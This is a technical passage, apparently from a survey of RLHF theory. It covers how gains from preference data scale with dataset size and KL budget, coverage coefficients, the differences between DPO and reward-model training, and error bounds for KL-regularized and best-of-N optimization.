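where K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows. Whichever of log n and K is smaller sets the limit.

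The result comes from a deliberately simple model with a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p, so p describes how much the data for some prompts help with others. The dataset contains n comparisons between pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of which prompts would come up later. The reference policy picks among suitable responses without using their rewards, so its average reward is the average of the pool. The trained policy can use all the labels in any way.

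For any such policy, the gain over the reference policy is at most

s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pn)}).

The proof consists of two separate bounds.

**The KL budget.** For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[eᶠ]. Let P describe the trained policy's choices and Q the reference policy's, and let f be t times the amount by which the chosen response's reward exceeds the average, for some positive number t. Under the reference policy this reward is normally distributed, which makes the logarithm at most t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives

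gain ≤ K/t + ts²/2.

This holds for every t, and t = √(2K)/s makes the right-hand side smallest, at s√(2K).

This step does not depend on the number or quality of the labels, so even a policy optimized against the exact gold rewards could not gain more than s√(2K). The early √KL rise in Gao and colleagues' curves has the same form as this bound.

**The number of comparisons.** n comparisons involve at most 2n different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Among the responses that do appear, an average of at most 2pn suit a given prompt. At best, the policy always picks the one with the highest gold reward, and the largest of about 2pn normal draws exceeds their mean by at most roughly s√(2 log(2pn)). To make this precise, let Z be the excess of the best suitable response over the average, or 0 if none is above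 average. Then

E[e^(tZ)] ≤ 1 + 2pn · e^(t²s²/2) ≤ (1 + 2pn) · e^(t²s²/2).

Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives the same expression as before, with log(1 + 2pn) in place of K, so choosing t the same way gives s√(2 log(1 + 2pn)).

This step is also optimistic, since it assumes the labels identify the best response perfectly. The logarithm appears because finding a better response by random search gets harder and harder.

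### A dataset that comes close to the limit

An upper bound is only informative if some method gets near it. Aouad and colleagues construct such a method by using all the comparisons on a small set of responses. They take m = √(2n) responses, rounded down, and compare every pair once. For n = 300,000, this gives 774 responses and 299,151 comparisons.

If the labels are clean, they reveal the complete ranking of the m responses. The reference policy picks uniformly among those that suit the prompt. The trained policy draws a random subset of them, with at most e^K members, and picks the member that ranks highest. Picking the best of k responses instead of a random one costs at most log k in KL, so this stays within the budget. The best of k normal draws is about √(2 log k) standard deviations above average when k is large, so the gain is close to

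s · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2n))}).

Apart from small constants, this bound differs from the upper bound only in having √n instead of n inside the logarithm. Since log √n is half of log n, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2 when p is fixed and n is large.

If annotators' noisy labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with reward gaps divided by a noise scale ω, the policy ranks each response by the share of its m − 1 comparisons that it won. As m grows, these shares converge and the reward lost through ranking mistakes tends to zero, so the eventual rate is the same as without noise.

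When ω equals s, the proof's bound on the lost reward falls below one standard deviation only when n exceeds about 10⁷⁰. Real losses are surely far smaller than this bound, but for noisy datasets of realistic size, the theory gives little more than a guess at the curve's shape.

The theory also describes a plateau rather than a decline. In the construction, the learned reward of each response is its expected gold reward given the labels. Any policy's average learned reward then equals its average gold reward, so optimizing harder never lowers gold reward on average. Real reward models are less well calibrated. A maximum-likelihood reward model can give its highest score to a response that won two comparisons by luck, and errors of this kind turn the plateau into a decline. The √min(log n, K) law describes how high the peak can be, but not how steeply quality falls after it.

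### The test with up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold reward. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison dataset, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and used the gold model to label 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass on these labels, with n ranging from 600 to 300,000.

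They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every n, they tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated the test with a different optimization method, which reweights the 8,192 responses by the exponential of the learned reward, as the ideal KL-regularized policy would. In the noisy condition, they sampled each label from the gold model's Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

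The team then plotted the peak rewards against different functions of n and fitted a straight line to each plot. An R² of 1 would mean a perfect fit.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log n | log n | √n | n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | clean | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
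| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | clean | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to n or √n, but it separates √log n from log n much less clearly. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, log n fits slightly better with noisy labels, and the difference is not significant with clean labels. √log n fits significantly better under both methods only for the larger reward models with clean labels. The two functions are hard to tell apart because they are nearly linear functions of each other over this range. If the gains followed √log n exactly, a line in log n would still fit the ten points with an R² of 0.998.

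Each training step used 600 comparisons, so the reward model received one update with the smallest dataset and 500 with the largest. The curve therefore mixes the effects of more data and more training. Gao and colleagues had checked for this by training on a small dataset for four epochs, which didn't help, but they used different models and much smaller steps in n.

The cap on N also fits awkwardly with the theory. Best-of-8,192 has a KL of at most about 8. If p were 1, this KL budget would become the tighter limit at about 1,500 comparisons, and further comparisons would not raise the ceiling. But the measured gains kept following the logarithmic curve up to 300,000 comparisons. The number of comparisons would remain the tighter limit throughout only if p were below about 0.005. Nobody has measured p, and it isn't clear how one would. The experiment is good evidence that returns to preference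 data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence that this theory explains why.

Aouad and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their proof assumes normally distributed rewards, but on the four prompts they examined, the gold rewards were skewed, with a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. A model judged the responses, and the test used no human preferences. They also didn't train a policy. Best-of-N and reweighting both choose among responses that the reference policy already gives, whereas reinforcement learning and DPO can move a policy to responses it would almost never have given. A reward model is most likely to be wrong about those responses.

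### What a logarithm means for data and for the KL budget

Multiplying n by 500, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises log n from 6.4 to 12.6 and the predicted gain by a factor of √(12.6/6.4), or about 1.4. To get another factor of 1.4, a developer would have to double log n again, which means squaring n to 90 billion comparisons. These figures leave out p. With p = 0.01 in the full formula, the first increase would multiply the ceiling by 1.8, because so few of the 600 comparisons would be relevant to a given prompt.

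Because the predicted gain depends on the logarithm of n, noise may also reduce the best achievable quality only a little, provided that the developer stops at the peak. Suppose that labels are wrong at a constant rate ε of 33.6%, and that this has the same effect as dividing n by 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 9.3. The predicted gain then falls by only 9% at n = 300,000 and by 19% at n = 600. This estimate covers only random flips, not systematic bias.

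Aouad and colleagues advise letting the KL budget grow like log(pn). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the labels unused, while a larger one exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors without raising the ceiling on quality. In best-of-N, KL is roughly log N − 1, so the rule means raising N in proportion to n. With ten times as many comparisons, N can be ten times as large, which adds only 2.3 units of KL.

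For the KL-regularized objective the adjustment is smaller still. If the learned rewards are roughly normal with standard deviation s, the ideal policy at a given β has a KL of s²/(2β²). Matching this to log(pn) gives

β = s / √(2 log(pn)).

If we again ignore p, a developer who goes from 600 comparisons to 300,000 should lower β by a factor of only 1.4. A tenfold cut in β would raise KL a hundredfold, far more than any realistic amount of new data could justify.

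The rule gives a rate of growth but no starting value, because p is unknown and different methods use up KL at different speeds. A developer would still have to find the best budget for each method by experiment on one dataset, and could then use the logarithm to adjust that budget as the dataset grows.

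## Coverage: how much the data say about the trained policy

A KL budget limits how far a policy moves from the reference policy, but the policy can still move to responses that are rare in the dataset. Two policies with the same KL can differ a hundredfold in how often their responses appear there. Researchers measure how well the data cover a policy's responses with a coverage coefficient, also called a concentrability coefficient. They took the idea from offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to learn good behaviour from a fixed dataset.

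### The coverage coefficient

Suppose that both responses in every preference pair come from the reference policy π₀. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, define the coverage coefficient of a policy π as

C(π) = E[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)],

where the average is over responses from π. It equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for any other. The worst-case version takes the largest ratio over all prompts and responses instead of the average, so it is never smaller than C(π).

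C(π) limits how much a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. An average over π is an average over π₀ in which each response has weight π/π₀, and the mean squared weight is C(π). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

average error under π ≤ √C(π) · (root-mean-square error under π₀).

If a reward model is typically off by 0.1 on the reference policy's responses and C(π) = 100, its average error on the new policy's responses can be as large as 1.

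In this example, one prompt has three possible responses, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. A dataset of 1,000 pairs contains 2,000 draws. The last row of the table is for a rarer response in a similar dataset.

| The policy always gives a response with reference probability | Expected draws in 1,000 pairs | C | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1,800 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
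| 0.09 | 180 | 11 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.2 | 10,000 | 9.2 |

In about 18 of the 20 times the 1% response is drawn, it is compared with the most common response. If the two are equally good, the fitted reward gap between them has a standard error of about 0.47. At β = 0.1, an error of that size in the 1% response's favor multiplies its odds by about 110.

Going from the 1% response to the one-in-10,000 response cuts the expected number of examples in the data by a factor of 100 but only doubles the KL. There is an 82% chance that the 1,000 pairs don't contain the rarer response.

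KL is even more misleading for a policy that gives a rare response only some of the time. Suppose a policy gives the one-in-10,000 response 10% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its C is 101, about the same as if it always gave the 1% response, but its KL is only 0.6 instead of 4.6. In general, KL is at most log C, while C can be far larger than e^KL. (C − 1 is the χ² divergence, which some training methods penalize for this reason.)

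Best-of-N can select a response only if it is among the N samples, so it raises the response's probability by a factor of at most N, and C is at most N. For the ideal KL-regularized policy with rewards between 0 and 1, the corresponding limit is e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

### When the data come from other models

Many preference datasets contain responses from other models. For these datasets, the denominator should be the distribution that produced the data, and staying close to the reference policy no longer guarantees good coverage.

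Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, illustrate this with a reference policy that gives three responses equally often, so no policy can have a C above 3 relative to it. The dataset mostly covers the good response and contains a single comparison of a bad one. They prove that in cases like this there is at least a 10% probability that the bad response wins by chance and DPO or IPO scores more than 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

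The opposite accident can make a model worse when it was already good. If the model's best response is rare in the data and happens to lose, training lowers that response's probability. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can reduce the reward by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%.

### Covering one policy or all of them

All-policy concentrability is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could produce. Single-policy concentrability is the coefficient of one policy, usually the best one. In the example with three responses, all-policy concentrability is 100, because training could produce a policy that always gives the 1% response. If the most common response is also the best, single-policy concentrability is 1.1.

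*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) points out that optimization can favour whatever responses the preference model overvalues. A method that simply maximizes the learned reward therefore generally needs all-policy coverage.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how a more cautious method avoids this. Suppose each response y has a true reward r(y) and a lower confidence bound L(y), a value that the true reward almost certainly exceeds. The method picks the response ŷ with the highest L. If y* is the best response, then L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*) and r(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ), so

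r(y*) − r(ŷ) ≤ r(y*) − L(y*).

The right-hand side contains only the uncertainty about the best response, so uncertainty about the other responses no longer matters. In the example, the number of comparisons needed would scale with 1.1 instead of 100.

The inequality also holds with any other response in place of y*, so if the best response is too rare to learn about, the method can still do nearly as well as the best well-covered one. Huang, Zhan and colleagues note that a method with a single-policy guarantee never ends up much worse than the reference policy, because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1.

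Without further assumptions, every method needs at least single-policy coverage. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) gives a short proof. Suppose there are three responses and the data cover only the first, which has a reward of 0. Either the second has a reward of 1 and the third 0, or the reverse. The data are identical in both cases. Any method must choose one of the two unseen responses at most half the time, so if that response is the good one, the method's expected reward is at least 0.5 below the best possible. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that single-policy coverage is also sufficient in problems with finitely many states and actions.

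### Why DPO needs more coverage than reward-based training

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs broader coverage than RLHF with a separate reward model, although the two methods start from the same objective and early papers often treated them as equivalent. DPO's guarantee requires a limit on the ratio π/π₀ for every possible policy π, so the reference policy π₀ must give every possible response at least some minimum probability. Reward-based training needs such a limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

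The difference comes from which responses each method uses to measure distance from the reference policy. Reward-based training computes the KL penalty on responses from the current policy, so it penalizes any drift toward strange responses. If learned rewards lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL from the reference can't exceed 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would outweigh any possible gain in reward. The DPO loss contains the same probability ratios, but only for responses in the dataset.

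Their counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy gives only the first two. Suppose DPO's implicit reward is 0.01 too low for both. At β = 0.1, each then gets only e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, of its ideal probability, and the remaining 9.5% must go to the third response. Since the reference policy never gives that response, the KL is infinite and the regularized objective is −∞. Reward-based training would therefore rule out this policy, even though its implicit reward is almost perfect on the data.

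This example is more extreme than any real language model, which gives every response some probability. If the reference policy gave the third response one time in a million, the extra KL penalty would be only about 0.1. Rashidinejad and Tian also criticize the argument for relying on events with probabilities approaching zero. The example shows that a bad policy can fit the data, but it doesn't show that training will find that policy. In the toy experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, however, DPO did move probability to sequences outside the data.

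The guarantee for reward-based training is also weak at common settings. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20, and even the ideal policy for the learned reward could give a response e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as often as the reference does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a bounded KL still allows exponentially large ratios, and they therefore conjecture that ordinary KL-regularized training needs more than single-policy coverage.

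The proposed method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and measures it on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. The experiments used Pythia models trained on Reddit summaries for one epoch, with three runs per setting and GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
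| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

In a five-epoch test with the larger model, HyPO also kept KL lower than DPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat, from 8.10 to 7.75, while the HyPO model scored 8.09. HyPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO.

HyPO penalizes KL directly, so its lower KL is unsurprising. The higher win rates are better evidence that the penalty helps, but the experiments didn't vary the coverage of the data, so they don't show that coverage is the reason. On summaries, HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO had in published results. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not explain the whole advantage of reward-based training, and suggest that reward models may also generalize better.

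### How similar responses share evidence

None of these ratios account for what a comparison involving one response reveals about others. For whole texts, this makes the ratios enormous. If every token in a 200-token response is 10% more likely under the trained policy than under the reference policy, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) prove that good coverage at each step does not, in general, make up for such large ratios when people judge only whole responses.

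In practice, a reward model that has learned that people dislike rambling can apply this to a rambling answer it has never seen. One way to account for such generalization is to describe each response by a vector of features φ(x, y) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. A comparison then tests only the difference d between two feature vectors. Let Σ be the average of ddᵀ over the dataset, which records how much the compared responses differed in each feature direction. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) measures coverage by

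√((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)),

where φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's responses and v is a fixed vector to compare it with. The result is large if the policy moves in a direction in which the compared responses hardly differed.

The coefficient includes the vector v because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the first feature cancels in every comparison, so the data provide no information about its weight. The coefficient for the first response is infinite with v = 0 but falls to 1 with v = (1, 0), because then only the second feature matters. The paper recommends using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

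An example adapted from Song and colleagues shows how much features can help. Three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1) and rewards 1, 5.5 and 10. The dataset compares only the first two, so the raw ratio for the third is infinite. But the third differs from the first in the same direction as the second does, and by twice as much, so its coefficient measured from the first response is only 2. A model that learns the gap of 4.5 between the first two can therefore predict that the third is best. DPO would then correctly lower the probability of both responses in the data and raise that of the third. (The reward weights are swapped here because the printed ones make the third response the worst instead of the best.)

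They also tested this with 100 simulated responses described by 16 features, using 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. Both DPO and reward-based training raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, and lowered that of the preferred responses. A second test used 500 responses that shared no features, with comparisons among only half of them. DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but the comparisons gave no information about which of those were good.

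Zhan and colleagues extend the idea from weighted sums to any class of reward functions. For each function r in the class, let e be its error in the reward gap between two responses. Their coefficient is the largest value, over all functions in the class, of

(average e between the policy's responses and a baseline's) / (root-mean-square e on the dataset's pairs),

or 0 if that value is negative. It is large only if some function in the class fits the data well but badly misjudges the new policy. If the baseline is the distribution that supplied one response in each pair, the coefficient is at most the square root of the worst-case ratio, measured against the distribution of the other response. It reaches that limit when the class contains every possible function, because then no response is informative about any other. A class that must give similar responses similar rewards can have a much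 smaller coefficient.

These smaller coefficients are only as trustworthy as the assumption that the true reward belongs to the class. If raters prefer 100-word answers to 50-word ones, a reward linear in length will give a 1,000-word answer an even higher score. Under the feature-based coefficient, that answer would still count as covered, up to a multiple, even if every rater would hate it.

### Measuring coverage in a real language model

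With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens, so nobody can search them for the largest ratio. If the data came from the reference policy, a developer can instead estimate the average ratio C(π) by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing their probabilities under both models and averaging the ratios. But a few rare responses can dominate this average. If one in 1,000 of the trained policy's responses has a ratio of a billion, those responses add a million to C(π), yet 500 samples have a 61% chance of missing them all.

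Even a reliable estimate of C might not be useful. Since C is at least e^KL, it is at least 570 billion for the smaller HyPO model in the table above and at least 3 × 10¹⁹ for the smaller DPO model. If evidence about one response had no bearing on others, no realistic preference dataset could support policies this far from the reference, but the HyPO model still won 46% of its comparisons. Its performance must depend mostly on generalization across responses, which the raw ratio does not measure.

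If the data came from people or from a model whose probabilities are unavailable, the denominator is unknown too. Single-policy concentrability also depends on the best policy, which is unknown because training is meant to find it.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends estimating proxies for coverage, such as density ratios and ridge leverage scores, and not deploying a policy when they indicate poor coverage. The ridge leverage score of a single response is φᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹φ, where the small constant λ keeps the result finite. For a language model, φ could be the network's internal representation of the response, so computing the score takes little compute. But Steier warns that applying linear theory to arbitrary deep-network features can produce false confidence.

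Such scores can also help decide what to label next. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* suggests comparing responses whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rule that picks the pairs on which plausible reward functions disagree most, and gives it an error bound at least as good as the one for random pairs. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) studies how coverage can improve during training if the current model supplies new responses for labelling.

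Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, replace the single coefficient with a coverage profile. For a target policy π and a starting model π₀, it is the probability that a response from π has a ratio of at least N:

Cov_N = P(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x) ≥ N).

The earlier policy, which gives a one-in-10,000 response 10% of the time, has a profile of 0.1 for N between 1 and 1,000 and 0 above 1,000. This shows that a tenth of its responses are very rare under the reference policy and the rest are not, which neither C = 101 nor KL = 0.6 shows. A few extreme ratios also can't dominate the profile, because each response counts only as above or below N.

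The coverage profile can be small even if KL is large. Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that KL grew in proportion to response length, while the profile didn't. During training, KL kept improving even when coverage got worse. For large N, the profile also predicted better than KL whether at least one of N samples would be correct. They prove that best-of-N falls short of the target policy's reward by roughly Cov_N.

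That result assumes that best-of-N can identify a correct answer, as when a program checks the solution. A good profile means that the starting model gives good responses often enough for sampling to find them. It doesn't mean that a reward model trained on n noisy comparisons will score them correctly, so it doesn't protect against overoptimization.

Chen and colleagues point out that neither the profile nor KL can be estimated in general when the data distribution is unknown, though they offer substitutes for choosing between checkpoints. But a developer who knows the probabilities under both the trained policy and its reference can estimate the trained policy's profile relative to the reference by counting samples.

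Some papers use "coverage" in a different sense. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) defines it as the share of prompts on which a model succeeds with at least a given probability, estimated from 16 responses per prompt. A model can score well on this measure even if the preference data contain almost no responses like its own.

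## Error bounds that combine bias, sampling error and unfinished training

An error bound combines the coverage of the data with n, β and the length of training to cap how much quality a trained policy can lose. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived a bound for DPO with three terms. Ignoring constant factors, after t steps of gradient descent the policy's average true reward falls short of the best possible by at most

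β · KL + d/(βn) + (1/β)(1 − β/n)ᵗ.

Here KL is the divergence of the best policy from the reference policy, and d is the number of features the policy uses to describe a response. The term β · KL is a bias, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits improvement even with perfect data. The term d/(βn) is sampling error, and the last term is the optimization error left when training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more is uninformative.

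### Why β has a best value

The bias is the reward that the ideal regularized policy π* gives up compared with the highest-reward policy. Because π* maximizes reward minus β times KL, it scores at least as well on that measure as the highest-reward policy, so the bias is at most β times the highest-reward policy's KL. For example, if the best response to a prompt has a reference probability of 1 in 22,000, a policy that always gives it has a KL of about 10, and the bias at β = 0.01 is at most about 0.1.

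The sampling error depends on β because β determines how strongly errors in the learned reward change the policy. Fitting d weights to n comparisons leaves a typical reward error of about √(d/n). The learned policy is π* with each response reweighted by exp(error/β). Its loss on the regularized objective is exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. For small errors, this loss is about the variance of the error divided by 2β, so it scales as d/(βn).

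With d = 100, n = 100,000 and KL = 10, and with constants ignored, the two terms are:

| β | Bias | Sampling error | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

The sum is lowest at β = √(d/(n · KL)), where it equals 2√(d · KL/n). Nika and colleagues recommend β of order √(d/n), which leaves out the KL. Here that would make β 0.032 and the sum 0.35.

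Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves both the best β and the lowest sum. Random label flips raise both. If a quarter of the labels are reversed and the developer corrects for the known flip rate, the dataset is about as informative as a clean one a quarter of its size, so the best β rises to 0.02 and the lowest sum to 0.4. Without a correction, flips also distort the fitted rewards, which adds an error that more data do not remove. The bound has no term for this error because Nika and colleagues assume that every label follows the Bradley–Terry model.

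The bounds also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the policy's log-probabilities before normalization are also weighted sums of known features, and that the policy's features are rich enough to express the reward. The number of comparisons must exceed a threshold that rises as β falls. The sampling error also has a hidden factor that is large if the compared responses hardly differed in some feature direction.

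### A smaller β also needs more steps

When β is small, the optimization error starts higher, at 1/β, and shrinks more slowly, because the factor (1 − β/n)ᵗ is close to exp(−βt/n). In the same example, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 6.9 million steps at β = 0.1, 92 million at β = 0.01 and 1.15 billion at β = 0.001, and each step uses the whole dataset. Real DPO runs often take a few hundred steps on small batches, so these numbers can't be used to predict how long real training takes.

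Ordinary training does take more steps when β is smaller, though. With plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, a tenfold cut in β requires about 100 times as many steps, because the margins have to be ten times as large and the gradients start ten times smaller. With Adam, it requires roughly ten times as many. The theorem, however, uses a learning rate proportional to 1/β². At that rate, a policy of the assumed form that starts from the reference policy follows the same path in z = βΔ at every β, so the number of steps should hardly depend on β. The proof's extra factor of 1/β looks like slack in the analysis.

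A more serious limitation is that the optimization error only falls with t, so the bound never worsens with further training. In practice, DPO models often peak within the first epoch. This doesn't contradict the bound, which is only an upper limit. But the bound includes the full sampling error from the first step, before the policy has learned any chance patterns in the data. It can therefore describe the harm from too little regularization but not from too many steps.

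### The bound with a separate reward model

For reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning, Nika and colleagues get

β · KL + √(d/n) + (1 − 1/n)ᵗ + e⁻ᵗ/β,

where d now counts the features of the reward. The last two terms are the optimization errors of the reward model and the policy. If both finish training, the sampling error is √(d/n), or 0.03 in the example, whatever β is. Nika and colleagues point out that a developer could then set β to 0 and remove the bias. The total would be 0.03, compared with 0.2 for DPO.

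In practice, removing the penalty makes overoptimization more likely. The bound still permits it because the √(d/n) term is written without its coverage factor, which is 1 divided by the square root of the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction. If that average is 0.0001, the factor is 100 and the error bound is 3, which is uninformative. Setting β to 0 is therefore safe only if the compared responses differ enough in every feature direction.

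The two bounds suggest that a separate reward model is better when the reward needs fewer features than the policy does, or when data are scarce. If the best weighted sum of features misses the true reward by up to a, the reward-model bound grows by 2a, however large n is. The DPO bound grows by 2a or by a term proportional to β, whichever is smaller, so lowering β as n grows could make the extra error vanish. This requires the best policy of the assumed form to stay within a bounded KL of π*, which isn't guaranteed because π* becomes more extreme as β falls.

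### Best-of-N: too few samples or too many

Best-of-N has no β, so N determines both how good the candidates are and how far selection can exploit the reward model's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take the reward model as given. Its errors may come from wrong labels, thin data or anything else, and e is their root-mean-square size on the reference policy's responses. For any comparison policy with worst-case coverage coefficient C, and for N ≥ C, they prove that best-of-N falls short of it by at most a constant times

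exp(−N/C) + √(N·e²).

Rejection sampling shows where both terms come from. It draws N responses from the reference policy π₀ and accepts each with probability π/(Cπ₀), where π is the comparison policy. An accepted response has exactly the distribution of π. Each draw has a 1/C chance of acceptance, so the chance that all N are rejected is (1 − 1/C)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−N/C).

Best-of-N chooses from the same N responses and always gets at least as high a learned reward as this procedure. The true reward may differ from the learned one, but any rule that picks one of N samples has a coverage coefficient of at most N, so its average reward error is at most √N · e.

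With C = 20 and e = 0.05, the bound is as follows.

| N | exp(−N/C) | √(N·e²) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 54 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 54, but that number depends on the ignored constants. For example, the argument above applies the reward error twice, once to best-of-N and once to the accept-or-reject procedure, which doubles the second term. With that doubling, the sum is lowest at N = 36, where it equals 0.77.

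Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss described by the growing term can occur. For any N above a constant, best-of-N loses about √N · e (up to logarithmic factors) on some problem, relative to a policy that the reference covers well. A separate lower bound applies to every possible method. When the average coverage coefficient C is at least 16, some problem forces a loss of at least ¼√(C·e²), or 0.056 for C = 20 and e = 0.05.

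Best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit when the worst-case coefficient is small and N is about C · log(1/e). If only the average coefficient is small, no choice of N guarantees a loss below the order of e^(2/3), which is 0.14 at e = 0.05, while the best methods achieve a loss of order e.

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using an open-source reward model. As N increased, accuracy first rose above the reference policy's and then fell, as the bound suggests.

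### Faster rates, measured against an easier target

At a fixed β, the sampling error shrinks like 1/n in the DPO bound and like 1/√n in the reward-model bound. Nika and colleagues take this as a sign that DPO does better when n is much larger than d. Later results weaken that conclusion by showing that methods that fit a reward model also reach 1/n if the shortfall is measured against π*, the best policy under the KL penalty, instead of the policy with the highest true reward.

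Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model overrates one of them. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 lowers the regularized objective by 0.011, and an error of 0.05 lowers it by 0.003. Halving the error cuts the loss almost fourfold because the objective is nearly flat around its maximum. Reward errors shrink like 1/√n, so the loss, which is roughly proportional to the squared error, shrinks like 1/n. This faster rate holds only when the errors are smaller than β. With larger errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the error itself and shrinks like 1/√n.

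*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave an early result of this kind, which relied on data that cover every policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, needed coverage only of π*. Their method replaces each estimated reward with a lower confidence bound, so almost all of its errors are underestimates. The learned policy then gives less probability than π* to the responses with the largest errors, and the loss depends only on errors under π*. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the true reward belongs to a known class of functions, and that the reference policy produced the data. The main theorem uses noisy numerical rewards as labels, and an appendix extends the result to comparisons.

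They also proved that the required number of labels must grow in proportion to π*'s coverage coefficient. Replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty removes this dependence on coverage, but it also changes the target, because the χ² penalty keeps even the ideal policy close to the reference.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reached the 1/n rate from comparisons without lower confidence bounds. But its error bound includes a factor of e^(1/β), which comes from the limit on π*'s probability ratios. At β = 0.01, this factor is about 10⁴³.

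For a finite number of prompts S and responses A, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, found the best possible rates up to logarithmic factors. With C as the worst-case coverage coefficient of π*, the loss is

- SAC/(βn) if β is above about √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) if β is below it.

The fast rate therefore starts at about n = SAC/β². With 1,000 prompts, three possible responses to each, C = 2.6 and β = 0.1, that is about 780,000 labels, which are again noisy numerical rewards for the reference policy's responses. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) finds the same two regimes when the penalty uses KL in the opposite direction.

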